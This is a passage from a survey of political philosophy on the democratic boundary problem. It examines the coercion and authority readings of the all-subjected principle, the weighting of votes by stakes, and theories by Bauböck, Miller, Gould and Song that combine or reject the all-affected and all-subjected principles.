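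### How much coercion is enough

A defender of the coercion reading can limit it by counting only coercion that seriously restricts someone's life. *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Miglino, 2021) describes a disagreement about which coercion meets this standard. Some theorists count only frequent and pervasive coercion, which would limit the constituency to long-term residents. Others hold that even a few rules can be enough if they interfere deeply with a person's plans, as migration rules do for someone who hopes to move.

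Miglino proposes to decide who counts as subject to a rule by asking how important the restricted area of life is, how many rules apply to the person, and how long the threat lasts. The area must be important and the threat must be lasting, but the person need not be under many rules. A tourist in a country that punishes smoking with ten years in prison loses the freedom to smoke for only a few days, which is too short a time to matter. Speed limits last for a driver's whole life but rarely restrict anything central to it. Border laws indefinitely restrict movement, which is important, so Miglino concludes that practically everyone in the world should have a say in every country's migration policy.

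These tests have problems. The tourist faces the threat for only a few days, but one cigarette could put him in prison for ten years, so the length of the threat is a poor guide to how much it restricts him. And if speed limits are too unimportant to count, nobody would have a right to vote on them, unless people get a say by being subject to the law as a whole rather than to each rule. The test of importance also depends on how much a rule matters to someone's life, and all-affected theorists have had great trouble finding a threshold for that.

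### How far a state claims authority

Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, argues that people are subject to a rule if the rule-maker claims the authority to regulate their conduct, and he rejects both coercion and domination as tests. He takes this from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz. Hart showed that the power to make rules comes from other rules, as when a constitution allows a parliament to legislate. Raz argued that such systems of rules claim *legitimate* authority, meaning that they claim to bind people morally as well as to control them. On this account, a parliament's constituency is everyone whose conduct the legal system claims the authority to regulate.

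Beckman's test counts a person as a subject if the government claims that she must obey, whether or not she really has a duty to. This matters because a person may have no duty to obey a government that denies her a vote. If only people with a real duty counted as subjects, the government could exclude her and then argue that she has no right to a vote because she has no duty to obey.

The test also covers organisations that cannot imprison anyone. The International Chess Federation, for example, claims authority over how its members play, and Beckman includes companies, unions and scout clubs too. His principle determines who must have a say in an organisation for it to count as democratic, but he doesn't say that all of these organisations must be democratic.

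Under this test, a state's constituency extends as far as its claim to authority, with no territorial limit. Residents must obey whatever the legislature enacts next, on any subject, while foreigners abroad can ignore nearly all of it. But states also claim a good deal of authority abroad. As Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, they have long claimed the right to prosecute pirates, and anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever the crime takes place. Many now claim the same right over anyone who plans or assists an act of terrorism. Goodin concludes that a great many foreigners should have a vote, at least on laws like these.

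Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, accepts this conclusion but denies that it is an objection. He argues that a state that makes laws for people abroad governs them, and that it is undemocratic to govern people without giving them a say. Doing so may still be right, all things considered, but it involves a democratic loss. He adds that a state can avoid this loss by not making such laws. Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, a state could not avoid the loss this way, since laws that it merely *could* make are enough to give everyone a claim.

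The principles do differ here, though perhaps less in practice, since no government is likely to repeal its law against counterfeiting to avoid having to give everyone in the world a vote. One could instead say that a person is subject to a state only if she must obey its laws in general. This excludes the foreign counterfeiter, but it also excludes foreigners whom a state singles out with one very harsh law.

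Voters can also claim authority over people who don't yet exist. In his dissertation, Bengtson imagines voters who decide that everyone born after a certain date must serve in the military for a year from the age of 19, to improve their character. He argues that the all-subjected principle gives these future people a claim to a say, because the law will bind them. Being able to repeal the law once they are old enough to vote may not be enough, since they may get that chance only a year before their service starts, and repeal may be very hard if the rule is part of a constitution.

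### Citizens abroad and resident non-citizens

The principle conflicts with most voting law even in more ordinary cases than that of counterfeiters. Beckman observes that nearly every state makes citizenship a condition of voting in national elections. Goodin notes that states first allowed soldiers stationed abroad to vote and later extended this to nearly all citizens living abroad. Foreigners who live permanently in a country, however, usually can't vote there. The table applies each reading to these groups and to some harder cases.

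| Person | Does the state coerce her? | Does it claim authority over her? | Does it dominate her if she has no say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident non-citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citizen settled abroad | Rarely | Only under some laws | Rarely |
| Tourist | Yes, briefly | Yes, briefly | Yes, briefly |
| Would-be immigrant | Abizadeh: yes. Miller: no | Yes, under its border laws | Yes, if officials can turn her away at will |
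| Foreign counterfeiter | Yes, if its threat is credible | Yes, under that law | Only if it can reach her |

Resident non-citizens have the strongest claim to a say under the all-subjected principle. They pay taxes and obey the same criminal law as their neighbours, and the state can also deport them. A government might answer that they could become citizens and have chosen not to. Valentini thinks this answer has some merit, although applying for citizenship involves hurdles. But it is a weak reply to the all-subjected principle, because these residents are subject to the state's rules throughout the years before they qualify, and the state decides how many years that takes.

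Citizens settled abroad are in the opposite position. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra argues that the principle gives them no vote, and this follows fairly directly on every reading. Dahl gave a reason for excluding them, in a passage that Andrić quotes, when he called it elementary fairness that people may not impose laws on others that they don't have to obey themselves. An expatriate who votes for a sales tax in a country she never visits does that. But a few laws still apply to her abroad. Her country of origin decides whether she keeps her citizenship and can renew her passport, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. If the principle applies to one law at a time, she should have a say only in those laws. If it applies to a state's power as a whole, she must have a vote on everything or on nothing, and neither fits her situation well.

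Tourists raise a similar difficulty, since a host country's laws bind them as soon as they arrive. Andrić replies that every theory faces this problem. The host country also affects its tourists, and because it governs them, there is some reason to give them a vote, even if other considerations outweigh it.

Valentini doubts that subjection comes in degrees, though most people would say that a tourist is less subject to the state than a resident is. When she lived in the United Kingdom, the British and American laws against theft both applied to her. She was more likely to have the chance to break the British one, but she would not have stolen anything in either country. If she was more subject to British law, she argues, that was only because it affected her more.

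Miller's distinction between preventing and compelling may help here, even if it fails to show that borders don't coerce. American law prohibited Valentini from doing certain things if she visited. British law could also require her to pay tax on her salary and impose new duties on her at any time, without her going anywhere or doing anything first. The two states therefore differed in how much of her conduct they claimed to direct, regardless of how well or badly she fared as a result.

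### A country that copies its neighbour's laws

Andrić's own objection to the principle concerns two imaginary countries. Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic code. To avoid writing its own, Lazyland passes a law that makes Bureaucracia's code valid in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia then plans to vote on a highway speed limit that the people of Lazyland strongly oppose.

If everyone a decision legally binds should have a say in it, the Lazylanders have a right to vote in Bureaucracia. Andrić finds this clearly wrong. The Bureaucracians are deciding how to drive on their own roads, and the speed limit will bind the Lazylanders only because the Lazylanders chose to copy it. He compares the Lazylanders to a man who resolves to copy all of someone else's decisions. If the other person buys a red hat, the man must buy one too, even if he would prefer blue, but this doesn't entitle him to a say in the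 other person's choice.

One reply is that only Lazyland's own law binds the Lazylanders, while Bureaucracia's code merely specifies what that law requires. Andrić answers that any lawyer in Lazyland would say the speed limit itself is binding there. Another reply is that the principle should ignore laws that bind people only indirectly. But a judge's sentence also binds indirectly, through the law that gives the judge her powers, and democrats don't want to exempt sentences from democratic control.

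The coercion reading doesn't give Lazylanders a vote in Bureaucracia in this version of the case, because only Lazyland's police enforce the speed limit in Lazyland. So Andrić adds an agreement under which Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's highways and fine anyone who speeds. Bureaucracia now both makes the rule and coerces Lazylanders who break it, so the coercion reading gives Lazylanders a vote in Bureaucracia. Andrić thinks this is just as wrong as before.

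These cases are weaker objections to a test like Beckman's. Andrić himself says that the Bureaucracians "do not presume to govern the Lazylanders". Lazyland's own legal system claims authority over them, and the foreign police act under an agreement that Lazyland made. If subjection depends on who claims authority over whom, the Lazylanders should have a say in Lazyland over whether to keep the copying law and the agreement, but no say in Bureaucracia. That seems right. Our reaction also depends on Lazyland being free to stop copying the code. If it copied the code because Bureaucracia would otherwise close the border to its exports, its people would have a better claim to a say, because Bureaucracia would be dominating them.

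Andrić also considers a version that includes only people who are *normally* subject to a state's decisions. The political theorist Eva Erman defends a principle of this kind, under which people who are subject to a state systematically and over time should have an equal influence on its decisions as a whole. This excludes both tourists and Lazylanders. Andrić responds with a case in which Bureaucracia declares that its traffic code applies in Lazyland and sends in its police uninvited. The Lazylanders are not normally subject to Bureaucracia, so the principle gives them no say, even though Bureaucracia is governing them against their will.

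He also objects that Erman's approach lets people vote on laws that exempt them, as when a federal law does not apply in one of the member states. This objection is less convincing, since accepting it would again leave rules for dentists to dentists alone. The case of the invading police is much harder to answer, and it suggests that being normally subject to a state is one way to get a say in its decisions but not the only one. Andrić has not given up on the all-subjected principle. His paper in a volume from the Institute for Futures Studies (2022) is, according to its subtitle, a conceptual argument for the principle.

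### The flat and the classroom

Valentini offers two simpler counterexamples. If someone insists on entering her flat, she or the police may use force to keep him out. It would be absurd to say this is justified only if he took part in her decision. Against the authority reading, she describes a teacher who decides what will be in an exam and whether pupils may leave their seats. The teacher claims authority over the pupils, but nobody thinks they must share in these decisions for her claim to be valid.

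Miller had used a case like that of the flat, and Abizadeh has a good reply, which is that democracy concerns how people make the law of trespass, not each use of it. The intruder should have a say in that law, like everyone else subject to it, but not in whether a particular owner lets him in. This reply also shows why a country's border differs from a front door. A householder and her neighbour can both vote on the law that protects her home, but a foreigner and the country that turns her away usually share no legislature that could decide when a country may turn people away.

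The teacher can begin her defence in the same way, because her authority comes from education law, which adults who were once pupils can vote to change. Beckman's principle raises no difficulty here either, because it applies only to groups that aim to be democratic, and a class of children need not aim to be. But the principle leaves open which groups should aim to be democratic, so it is of little use to someone who wants a say in an organisation that has never offered her one.

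Bengtson argues that if people should have a say in rules because rules limit their self-government, which is the usual reason for the all-subjected principle, it shouldn't matter whether a state makes the rules. He imagines Susan, a low-skilled worker at a time of mass unemployment, whose boss introduces a compulsory drug test every Thursday. She can't realistically leave, so the rule limits her self-government at least as much as many laws do. Bengtson says the same of a woman whose family expects her to do most of the housework, and concludes that the principle requires democracy at work and at home. He leaves readers to decide whether this counts for or against the principle. Giving employees a say in workplace rules isn't absurd, and the housework example seems to support democracy in the family more than it counts against the principle.

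### What a vote gives someone who loses

Self-government is also the weak point in the case for the principle. The traditional idea is that people who help to make a law obey only themselves when they obey it. Suppose a hundred residents vote on the swimming ban and it passes 60 to 40. The 40 who opposed it face the same ban and the same fine as if the town had never asked them, and voting gave them no control over whether they may swim. Valentini calls the claim that taking part preserves their autonomy mostly metaphorical.

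She also doubts that having a vote is enough to create a duty to obey. Suppose a neighbourhood holds a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. One resident has no interest in the scheme and doesn't use her vote. The others approve it and send her a bill. Intuitively, having had a vote doesn't oblige her to pay.

Abizadeh could accept both points. He says that a law is democratically legitimate *only if* the people subject to it have a right to take part, which doesn't imply that taking part is enough or that it removes the coercion. He still needs to explain why taking part helps to justify coercing the losers. One explanation is that, over many votes, each resident will sometimes be in the majority, and in exchange for accepting her defeats she gets other people's obedience when she wins. This works reasonably well where majorities shift, but it fails for a permanent minority,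 such as a small religious group whose neighbours always vote together. Such a group may remain as exposed to the majority's will as it would be without the vote.

Valentini suggests a better explanation, though she doesn't think it rescues the principle. Taking part expresses people's equal status and gives them a sense that the decision is partly theirs. A resident without a vote must obey people who gave her judgement no weight, whereas an outvoted citizen's judgement counted as much as anyone else's. This also answers Bengtson's objection that a group governs itself just as well if one member has no vote, because excluding someone can give her a lower status than everyone else even if it doesn't change the result.

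This may not explain why coercion should matter more than other ways of affecting people. Valentini thinks that both can reduce autonomy, coercion by bending a person's will and other effects by taking away her options, sometimes drastically. The woman who can no longer drink from the river has lost more than a resident who faces a fine for swimming in it. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) also finds serious difficulties in even the best account of being subject to the law, and suggests treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one.

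If equal status is what matters, the two women differ because the town claims that the resident owes it obedience, while it harms the woman downstream without making that claim. Someone who claims a right to another person's obedience claims a kind of superiority over her. An equal vote is a fitting response to that claim, though perhaps not to a harm. This supports the authority reading over the coercion reading, since the town makes the same claim whether or not it attaches a fine.

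The principle also excludes everyone whom the state doesn't command, and equal status gives much less reason for that. Dahl's point about fairness justifies excluding the expatriate who votes for a tax that she will never pay, but it is hard to see how it applies to the woman downstream. Her vote against the discharge would limit what the town may do to her own drinking water, and she would live with the result as much as anyone in the town.

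## Whether people with more at stake should get more votes

An ordinary election gives everyone inside the boundary one vote and everyone outside it none. This fits poorly with the all-affected principle, because stakes come in degrees. Suppose a town gives a vote to anyone who could lose at least 10 units. Someone who could lose 9.9 units gets no vote, while someone who could lose 10 gets as much power as someone who could lose 1,000. Any threshold produces a jump like this, and the natural way to remove it is to let votes rise with stakes. Arrhenius does this in his version of the principle, under which people should have more influence the more a decision affects them.

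Weighting also makes a huge electorate less alarming. In Lagerspetz's case of a thousand affected people among a million others, suppose each of the thousand has a stake of 1 and each of the million a stake of 0.0001. With equal votes the million can do as they please, but with weighted votes they have a total of only 100 against 1,000. (Tiny stakes can still add up. If eight billion people each had a stake of 0.0001, they would outweigh the thousand by 800 to one.)

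The all-subjected principle usually supports equal votes. A swimming ban binds a keen swimmer and a person who hates water equally, although the swimmer loses much more. The philosopher Niko Kolodny calls a decision democratic when everyone subject to it has an equal opportunity to influence it, a definition that appears in *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* (2022).

This would change if some people were more subject to the law than others, a possibility that Arrhenius leaves open. On the coercion reading, some clearly are. A state controls nearly every hour of a prisoner's day, so if more coercion meant more votes, the prisoner would have many more than the judge who sentenced him. The authority reading avoids this result because the state's claim that people must obey the laws that apply to them is as strong for the judge as for the prisoner.

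### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." By stakes they mean effects on how well someone's life goes as a whole, which include more than money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't give someone a stake in it. They think citizens have roughly equal stakes in a general election, so equal votes are appropriate there. When a decision mainly affects one district, they think its residents should have most of the power over it, as local government already allows.

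Giving more votes to people with more at stake differs from John Stuart Mill's scheme, which gave educated people extra votes because he expected them to judge better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme because, they argue, knowing more than other people doesn't give someone the right to represent those people's interests. Experts may still persuade others before the vote.

They also claim that individual rights follow from the same principle. Only I have a stake in what I think, so I should have all the power over it. The argument works less well for Nozick's suitors, who do have a stake in whom the woman marries. Strict proportionality would give them some power over her choice, and if their combined stake were larger than hers, they could choose her husband. Arrhenius would give her a veto because her interest is so vital. That is surely right, but a veto doesn't give her power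 in proportion to her stake, so this right, at least, doesn't follow from proportionality.

### Why a weighted vote can pick the better option

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their proposal with a theorem. In the simplest version there are two options, *x* and *y*. Let *u*(*x*) be how well off a person would be under *x*, and give each person this many votes:

- Weight = the size of the difference between *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*), ignoring its sign

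Everyone then votes for the option that is better for them. The votes for *x* add up to what its supporters would gain from having *x* rather than *y*, and the votes for *y* add up to what its supporters would lose. So *x* wins exactly when the gains are larger than the losses, meaning that total utility is higher under *x*. If the vote is tied, total utility is the same under both options and any tie-breaker will do, as Katharina Berndt Rasmussen notes in a paper in Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022).

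The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

- A unit of utility means the same for everyone, so that one person's loss can be compared with another's gain.
- Whoever assigns the votes knows the size of each person's stake.
- Everyone with a stake has a vote and uses it.
- Each person knows which option is better for them and votes for it.

The last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect that people who vote for the common good will mostly add to the majority for the better option. Children and future people are a problem for the third assumption, since they have stakes but can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give their share of power to trustees. On the main political issues, they would spread the children's share over the whole electorate rather than give parents extra votes. But if every adult already has one vote,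 adding the same amount to each doesn't change the result, so the children are no better protected.

With more than two options, each pair needs its own set of weights. Suppose three voters would get the following utility from three options:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 6 |

With equal votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. With weighted votes, B beats A by 5 to 3 and C by 8 to 5, and A beats C by 5 to 4. The cycle disappears because the results now follow the totals, which can always be put in order.

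Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote still has a purpose after all these stakes have been measured, because the weights show how much a decision matters to someone but not which side they are on. It is sometimes possible to know the first without the second. A council may know that a new road matters most to the people living beside it, but not whether they would prefer a quieter street or a quicker journey. But to set exact weights, the council has to work out how each person would fare under both options, and by then it usually knows who prefers what.

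### Sixty people gain and forty lose

Suppose the town's by-law on river waste would save money for sixty townspeople, who would gain 1 unit each. Forty people across the border would lose 3 units each, and nobody else would be affected. The gains would total 60 units and the losses 120.

| Who votes, and how | For | Against | Result | Change in total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hundred, one vote each | 60 | 40 | Passes | −60 |
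| All hundred, weighted by stake | 60 | 120 | Fails | 0 |
| Only the sixty, because the by-law doesn't bind the others | 60 | 0 | Passes | −60 |

If everyone votes and nobody switches sides, the forty lose with an equal vote just as they would with none. But an equal vote gives them a chance, since they would win if they persuaded eleven of the sixty to switch sides, or if twenty-one of the sixty stayed at home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that equal votes can produce the same result as weighted votes when people who care less don't bother to vote. But nobody can rely on that, and turnout could just as easily hurt the people with most at stake if they find it hardest to vote.

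Weighting doesn't favour minorities as such. If each of the forty lost less than 1.5 units, the by-law would pass under weighted votes too. If a hundred people each gained 1 unit while one person lost 50, the hundred would win by 100 votes to 50, however terrible a loss of 50 might be. Anyone who objects to utilitarianism because it lets many small gains outweigh one person's ruin should object to this voting rule for the same reason.

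Berndt Rasmussen asks which rule people would choose if they didn't know what decisions they would face or how much would be at stake for them. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that they should choose simple majority rule, because they could then expect to get their way most often. She replies that people should care more about getting their way when more is at stake for them, and so would choose weighted voting.

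In the by-law example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred people has a 60% chance of getting her way under equal votes and a 40% chance under weighted votes. But she loses 0.6 units on average under equal votes and nothing under weighted votes, which gives her a reason to choose the weighted rule. She may no longer have that reason once she learns that she is one of the sixty.

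### Three ways to weight votes

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, compare three criteria for weighting votes. They defend the one they call independent proportionality, under which a person's share of the votes on each decision equals her share of the total stakes, whatever votes she has on other decisions.

Angell and Huseby defend giving more votes to people with more at stake by appealing to autonomy. Imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who don't. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one, and nobody gets what matters most to them. If the person with the large stake has more votes than the other two combined, all three proposals pass. Angell and Huseby stress that they aren't trying to maximise autonomy, since that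 could justify taking votes from a few people to give many others more control over their lives.

The second criterion comes from *Double Voting* (Goodin and Tanasoca 2014), which asks why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. Goodin and Tanasoca think everyone should have equal power over the world through voting, so a person with interests in two countries should vote in both but divide a fixed amount of voting power between them. This is attractive because somebody with property in ten countries gets no more power overall than somebody with property in one. Each person also decides for herself where her votes matter most, so no official has to estimate her stakes.

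Unlike independent proportionality, a fixed number of votes per person protects people with one serious problem better than people with several. Suppose the hundred people in the river case face four decisions and have four votes each. If the sixty care equally about all four, they will put 60 votes behind the by-law, and the forty can defeat it by putting two votes each against it, for a total of 80. But if all four decisions threaten the forty equally, they have to spread their votes too, and they lose every time by 60 to 40.

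Angell and Huseby raise a different objection, using the case of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with someone in Australia, so Australia's border rules now matter equally to them. Albert's French vote already gives him more power than Brita has, because France has more power in the world than Sweden. To equalise their power, his vote in Australia would have to count for less than hers. This seems unfair, which suggests that power over the world is the wrong thing to equalise.

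Their third criterion is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to people who are badly off. They attribute it to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who want democratic decisions to promote social justice. The full version of the theorem applies a function to each person's utility, such as a square root, that rises more slowly as people become better off. Suppose the by-law raises the utility of each of the sixty from 1 unit to 2 and lowers that of each of the forty from 100 to 97. With square roots, each of the sixty gets about 0.41 votes and each of the forty about 0.15. The by-law now passes by roughly 25 to 6, although it still reduces total utility.

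Angell and Huseby object that this gives more votes to a poor person whom a decision barely affects than to a better-off person whose whole future depends on it. That seems to misread the proposal. The theorem's weights measure how much difference the decision makes to each person, so a poor person who gains or loses almost nothing will usually have very few votes. Their stronger objection is that people disagree about how much priority the badly off should have, and a democracy should decide such questions together. Choosing the function settles this question before anyone votes, and in the river case that choice alone reverses the result.

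### Who would measure the stakes

Weighting votes by stakes gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the weights. In the original river case, if an official values each downstream loss at 1.4 units instead of 3, the forty get 56 votes and lose. The forty have good reason to expect this if the official answers to the town. The official would also need to know about people's health, income and plans, and Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting this information might intrude too far on people's privacy.

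Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the principle is a guide and doesn't need exact weights. They say people with larger stakes should have more power, and that rough indicators of those stakes, such as where people live, are often good enough. This is a fair defence of local government but a weaker one of the theorem, which guarantees the better result only when the weights are right.

Money is the easiest indicator of stake to measure, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey give shareholder votes as an existing example of weighting. But one share, one vote tracks money invested, which is a poor guide to how much a company's decisions matter to someone. A billionaire with 1,000 shares may hardly notice if the company fails, while a pensioner with 100 shares could lose all her savings, yet the billionaire has ten times as many votes. The company's workers and the neighbours who breathe its factory's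 fumes have no votes unless they buy shares. So shareholder voting at most weights votes by investors' financial stakes, and it probably does that inaccurately. Co-operatives deliberately give each member one vote instead, so that power doesn't collect among those who put in the most capital, as Fulton (2019) explains in *The Power of Two*, though he thinks this ignores how strongly members feel about particular projects.

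The worry about money applies to stake-weighting too, since rich people own things in many places and many decisions affect what they own. Angell and Huseby answer that losing a large sum may matter less to a billionaire than losing a traditional way of life does to a small, poor community. They also think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. They admit that some rich people would still have more total influence than some poor people.

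If officials can't be trusted to measure stakes, people could report their own, but everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. If each of the sixty claimed a stake of 3, they would have 180 votes and win. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, voters have no more to gain from voting dishonestly than under simple majority rule, but this doesn't stop anyone from lying about their stakes while the weights are being set.

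A limited supply of votes discourages exaggeration, because a vote used on one question can't be used on another. Casella and Gelman (2006), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, studied a modest version in which everyone has one regular vote on each proposal and some bonus votes to use wherever they like. They found that if supporters and opponents don't differ systematically in how much they care, some number of bonus votes always gives people higher expected utility than simple majority voting.

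This looks like the most workable form of weighting, but it measures how strongly people feel, not how much they have at stake, so nosy preferences would count in full.

### Whether unequal votes are an insult

Kolodny has another objection to unequal votes, which is that they give some people a higher standing than others. He thinks that if a procedure gives anyone a say, "it should give everyone an equal say". Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, replies that people can still relate as equals when votes are weighted by stakes. Giving white people extra votes because they are white treats black people as inferior, but giving people whose homes may flood more votes on a flood barrier doesn't treat anyone that way. Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further and argue that equal votes can be disrespectful, since they let people who hardly care overrule those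 with a great deal to lose.

*One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* compares equal votes with a system that differs only by giving the worst-off person one extra vote. It is hard to see how this extra vote would make anyone else less able to protect their interests or govern themselves, or make them inferior to the person who receives it. People with equal votes can also have inferior status, as members of a permanent minority may. These cases show that equal votes are neither always necessary nor always enough for people to relate as equals. But one extra vote among millions is a very small departure from equality, so accepting it doesn't tell us much about a system in which some people regularly have three times as many votes as others.

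Unequal votes would probably be less insulting if the weights changed from one decision to the next. A woman with few votes on a flood barrier may have many on the closure of her local hospital, so she has no lasting reason to feel inferior. But someone who is old, lives alone and owns very little might learn from an official list that he has less at stake than other people in almost every public decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to rank ordinary adults by moral competence partly because a publicly recognised low rank would hurt the people given it. A low weight could hurt him in a similar way, because he might understandably see it as a judgement of his worth, though it isn't one.

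## Theories that combine the two principles or reject both

The argument over weighted votes assumes that people who are affected by a decision, or subject to it, should get a vote of some size. Bauböck (2018), in *Democratic inclusion*, rejects that assumption. He thinks both principles are sound but that neither should determine who votes. For that purpose he adds another principle, which includes people with a stake in belonging to a political community. (A stake in this sense depends on how much someone's life is bound up with the community as a whole, rather than on what she could gain or lose from one decision.)

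### What each connection entitles people to

| A person's connection | What it entitles her to | How she might get it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision on the agenda actually affects her interests | Representation of her interests before the decision | Hearings, consultative bodies, talks between governments |
| She is subject to a government's jurisdiction | Equal protection of her rights, and a chance to contest decisions | Courts, ombudsmen, freedom to protest |
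| Her autonomy and well-being depend on a community's governing itself and flourishing | Citizenship, which for adults normally includes a vote | Elections and referendums |

In the river case, the town would have to hear the woman downstream before deciding, but it wouldn't have to give her a vote. It would have to protect the resident non-citizen's rights as fully as a citizen's and let her challenge the by-law. She would also get a vote in town elections, because Bauböck thinks local citizenship should depend only on residence. To vote in national elections, she would first have to become a citizen, which he thinks long-term residents should be free but not forced to do.

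To show that consultation and protection are not enough for democracy, he imagines an enlightened monarch who appoints a government that listens to everyone its policies affect, respects everyone's rights and obeys the courts. Nobody would call this government democratic, because it wasn't elected.

Defenders of the two principles will answer that their versions always included a vote. Bauböck considers this circular, since a government's reach would then define the people who are supposed to have authorised it. The circularity seems less serious over time, because the people one government rules can elect the next. His example of Algeria is more convincing. French law treated Algeria as part of France until 1962. If subjection to French rule was what mattered, Algerians had a claim to vote in French elections but no claim to independence.

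Goodin concluded that the electorate should be worldwide because everyone has an interest in what reaches the ballot. Bauböck also tries to avoid this conclusion. He reserves control of the agenda for a community's members, so outsiders have a claim to be heard only on options already under discussion. This reduces the number of claims, but it fails people whom a government ignores. For example, a rich country that never discussed sending money abroad would not owe poor foreigners a hearing.

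He suggests that decisions with large effects across a border, such as opening a nuclear power station beside it, should require a majority in a referendum in each country. A single count would let the larger country decide. In the example of the levy, separate majorities give a sensible result in both versions, because the money moves only if the citizens agree to send it and the foreigners agree to take it. But the rule favours the status quo. If the town had been discharging waste for years, it could veto a proposal to stop.

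### A beach bar and a warming planet

Two critics in the same volume attack this scheme from opposite sides. Miller argues that Bauböck still gives affected outsiders too much. Suppose the British government raises taxes on consumption, so British families take fewer holidays and a bar on a Greek beach goes out of business. The tax severely affects the owner's interests, but Miller thinks it obvious that the government owes him neither a hearing nor a justification, because anyone who opens a beach bar should expect bad years and prepare for them.

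He would replace the all-affected principle with a rule against causing serious harm abroad that the victims could not reasonably avoid. When a decision might break that rule, the people at risk should often have a hearing, since they know best how to prevent the harm. His proposal protects the woman downstream and excludes the owner of the bar. But it counts only harms, an approach Bengtson argued against, so it may leave out the foreigners who would gain from the levy.

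Carens worries that the scheme leaves too much of the present world in place. Bauböck treats a plurality of separate political communities as a basic condition of democracy. Carens replies that a world assembly with limited powers could exist alongside states, and that problems such as climate change seem to need one. He argues that nobody has shown the idea to be incoherent or undemocratic, though he doesn't recommend such an assembly and expects states to do most of the work on climate for now.

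He also thinks the worst feature of the state system is that it serves people in rich countries at the expense of most of humanity. This seems the more serious criticism, because a hearing before each decision would do little for people whose main disadvantage is that others control the important decisions.

Gould (2024), in *Taming Economic Power*, combines the principles differently. Gould argues that people who take part in an institution with shared goals, whether a company or a state, should have equal rights to decide its direction, even if the institution doesn't coerce them. Outsiders have a right to democratic input when a decision could seriously affect their ability to realise their basic human rights. That input may be a hearing, but it may have to be full participation if the decision could affect outsiders more than the decision makers.

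Gould's threshold would probably exclude the bar owner, at least if he could find other work, and unlike Miller's rule it doesn't obviously exclude people who need help. Gould also goes further than Bauböck by allowing an outsider's claim to grow into a claim to a vote. But people would have to agree on a list of basic human rights, and on what counts as seriously affecting those rights, before they could agree on who takes part.

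### How a change of agenda can change the voters

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that theorists go wrong by choosing the voters after everything else has been settled. He distinguishes three features of any democratic body:

- Domain: the area and the people to which its decisions apply.
- Constituency: the people entitled to take part in making those decisions.
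- Scope: the issues it may decide.

Oxford City Council, for example, makes decisions about rubbish collection in the city but not about health services, and Miller sees nothing obviously undemocratic in that.

These features have to fit one another. Suppose the council of the town on the river decides only about parks and the library. The town's residents are plainly the right voters. If a new law adds licensing discharges into the river to the council's agenda, the residents alone no longer seem to be the right voters, even though nobody has moved and the town's borders haven't changed.

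The council could give people downstream a vote, though they might then be voting on the library too. The government could instead take discharges off the council's agenda, or the two countries could set up a river authority whose domain and voters span both sides of the border. We can't tell which of these is best just from knowing who drinks the water. Miller similarly argues that fishermen's obvious interest in fishing quotas doesn't settle whether a local, national or regional body should set them.

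Miller treats far-reaching criminal laws in the same way. Goodin would widen the electorate to match the reach of such laws, but Miller concludes that they reach too far. He thinks a state should leave cross-border crime to agreements with other states unless it is defending itself.

He also points out that a small group of new voters might lose every vote, and that its arrival might make the majority more hostile to it. So he wants boundaries drawn around people who can have roughly equal influence over a long series of decisions. Their interests must overlap enough that the same people don't always lose.

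This requirement is sensible, but it weakens the case for putting the woman downstream in the town's electorate as her interests clash more regularly with the town's, which is when she most needs protection. Miller would have to protect her by limiting what the town may decide or by creating a body for the whole river, and the town may refuse to cooperate with either.

### Whether voting together can create solidarity

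Miller also wants voters to have some solidarity, and solidarity is central to Song's argument that the electorate should normally match the territory of a state. She means that people give some weight to each other's interests for their own sake. Voters need solidarity to listen to opponents and to give up a position today in the hope that others will do the same later. They also need it to support aid to the poor, without which poorer citizens have much less chance to influence politics.

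She thinks both the all-affected principle and the coercion principle would destroy these conditions, because the electorate would either change with every decision or include everyone in the world. People who met for a single vote would have little reason to make concessions, and their representatives would not know whom they were accountable to afterwards.

The evidence about size is less clear than the argument. Song cites studies in which turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but the main difference is between those countries and all the rest. High turnout there needn't be a sign of solidarity, since people may vote more because each vote counts for more or because parties can reach them more easily. Another study found that larger countries score slightly better on some measures of democracy. Song fairly objects that one of these measures rated Switzerland as fully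 democratic in the 1840s, long before Swiss women could vote. We can't learn much from any of these studies about how an electorate larger than any state's would behave.

The usual reply is that almost any group can develop enough solidarity by making decisions together for long enough. History gives this some support. Song herself says that the state *has become* the main site of solidarity, and Bauböck observes that state policies often produced national feeling. If states could create solidarity among strangers, other lasting institutions might too.

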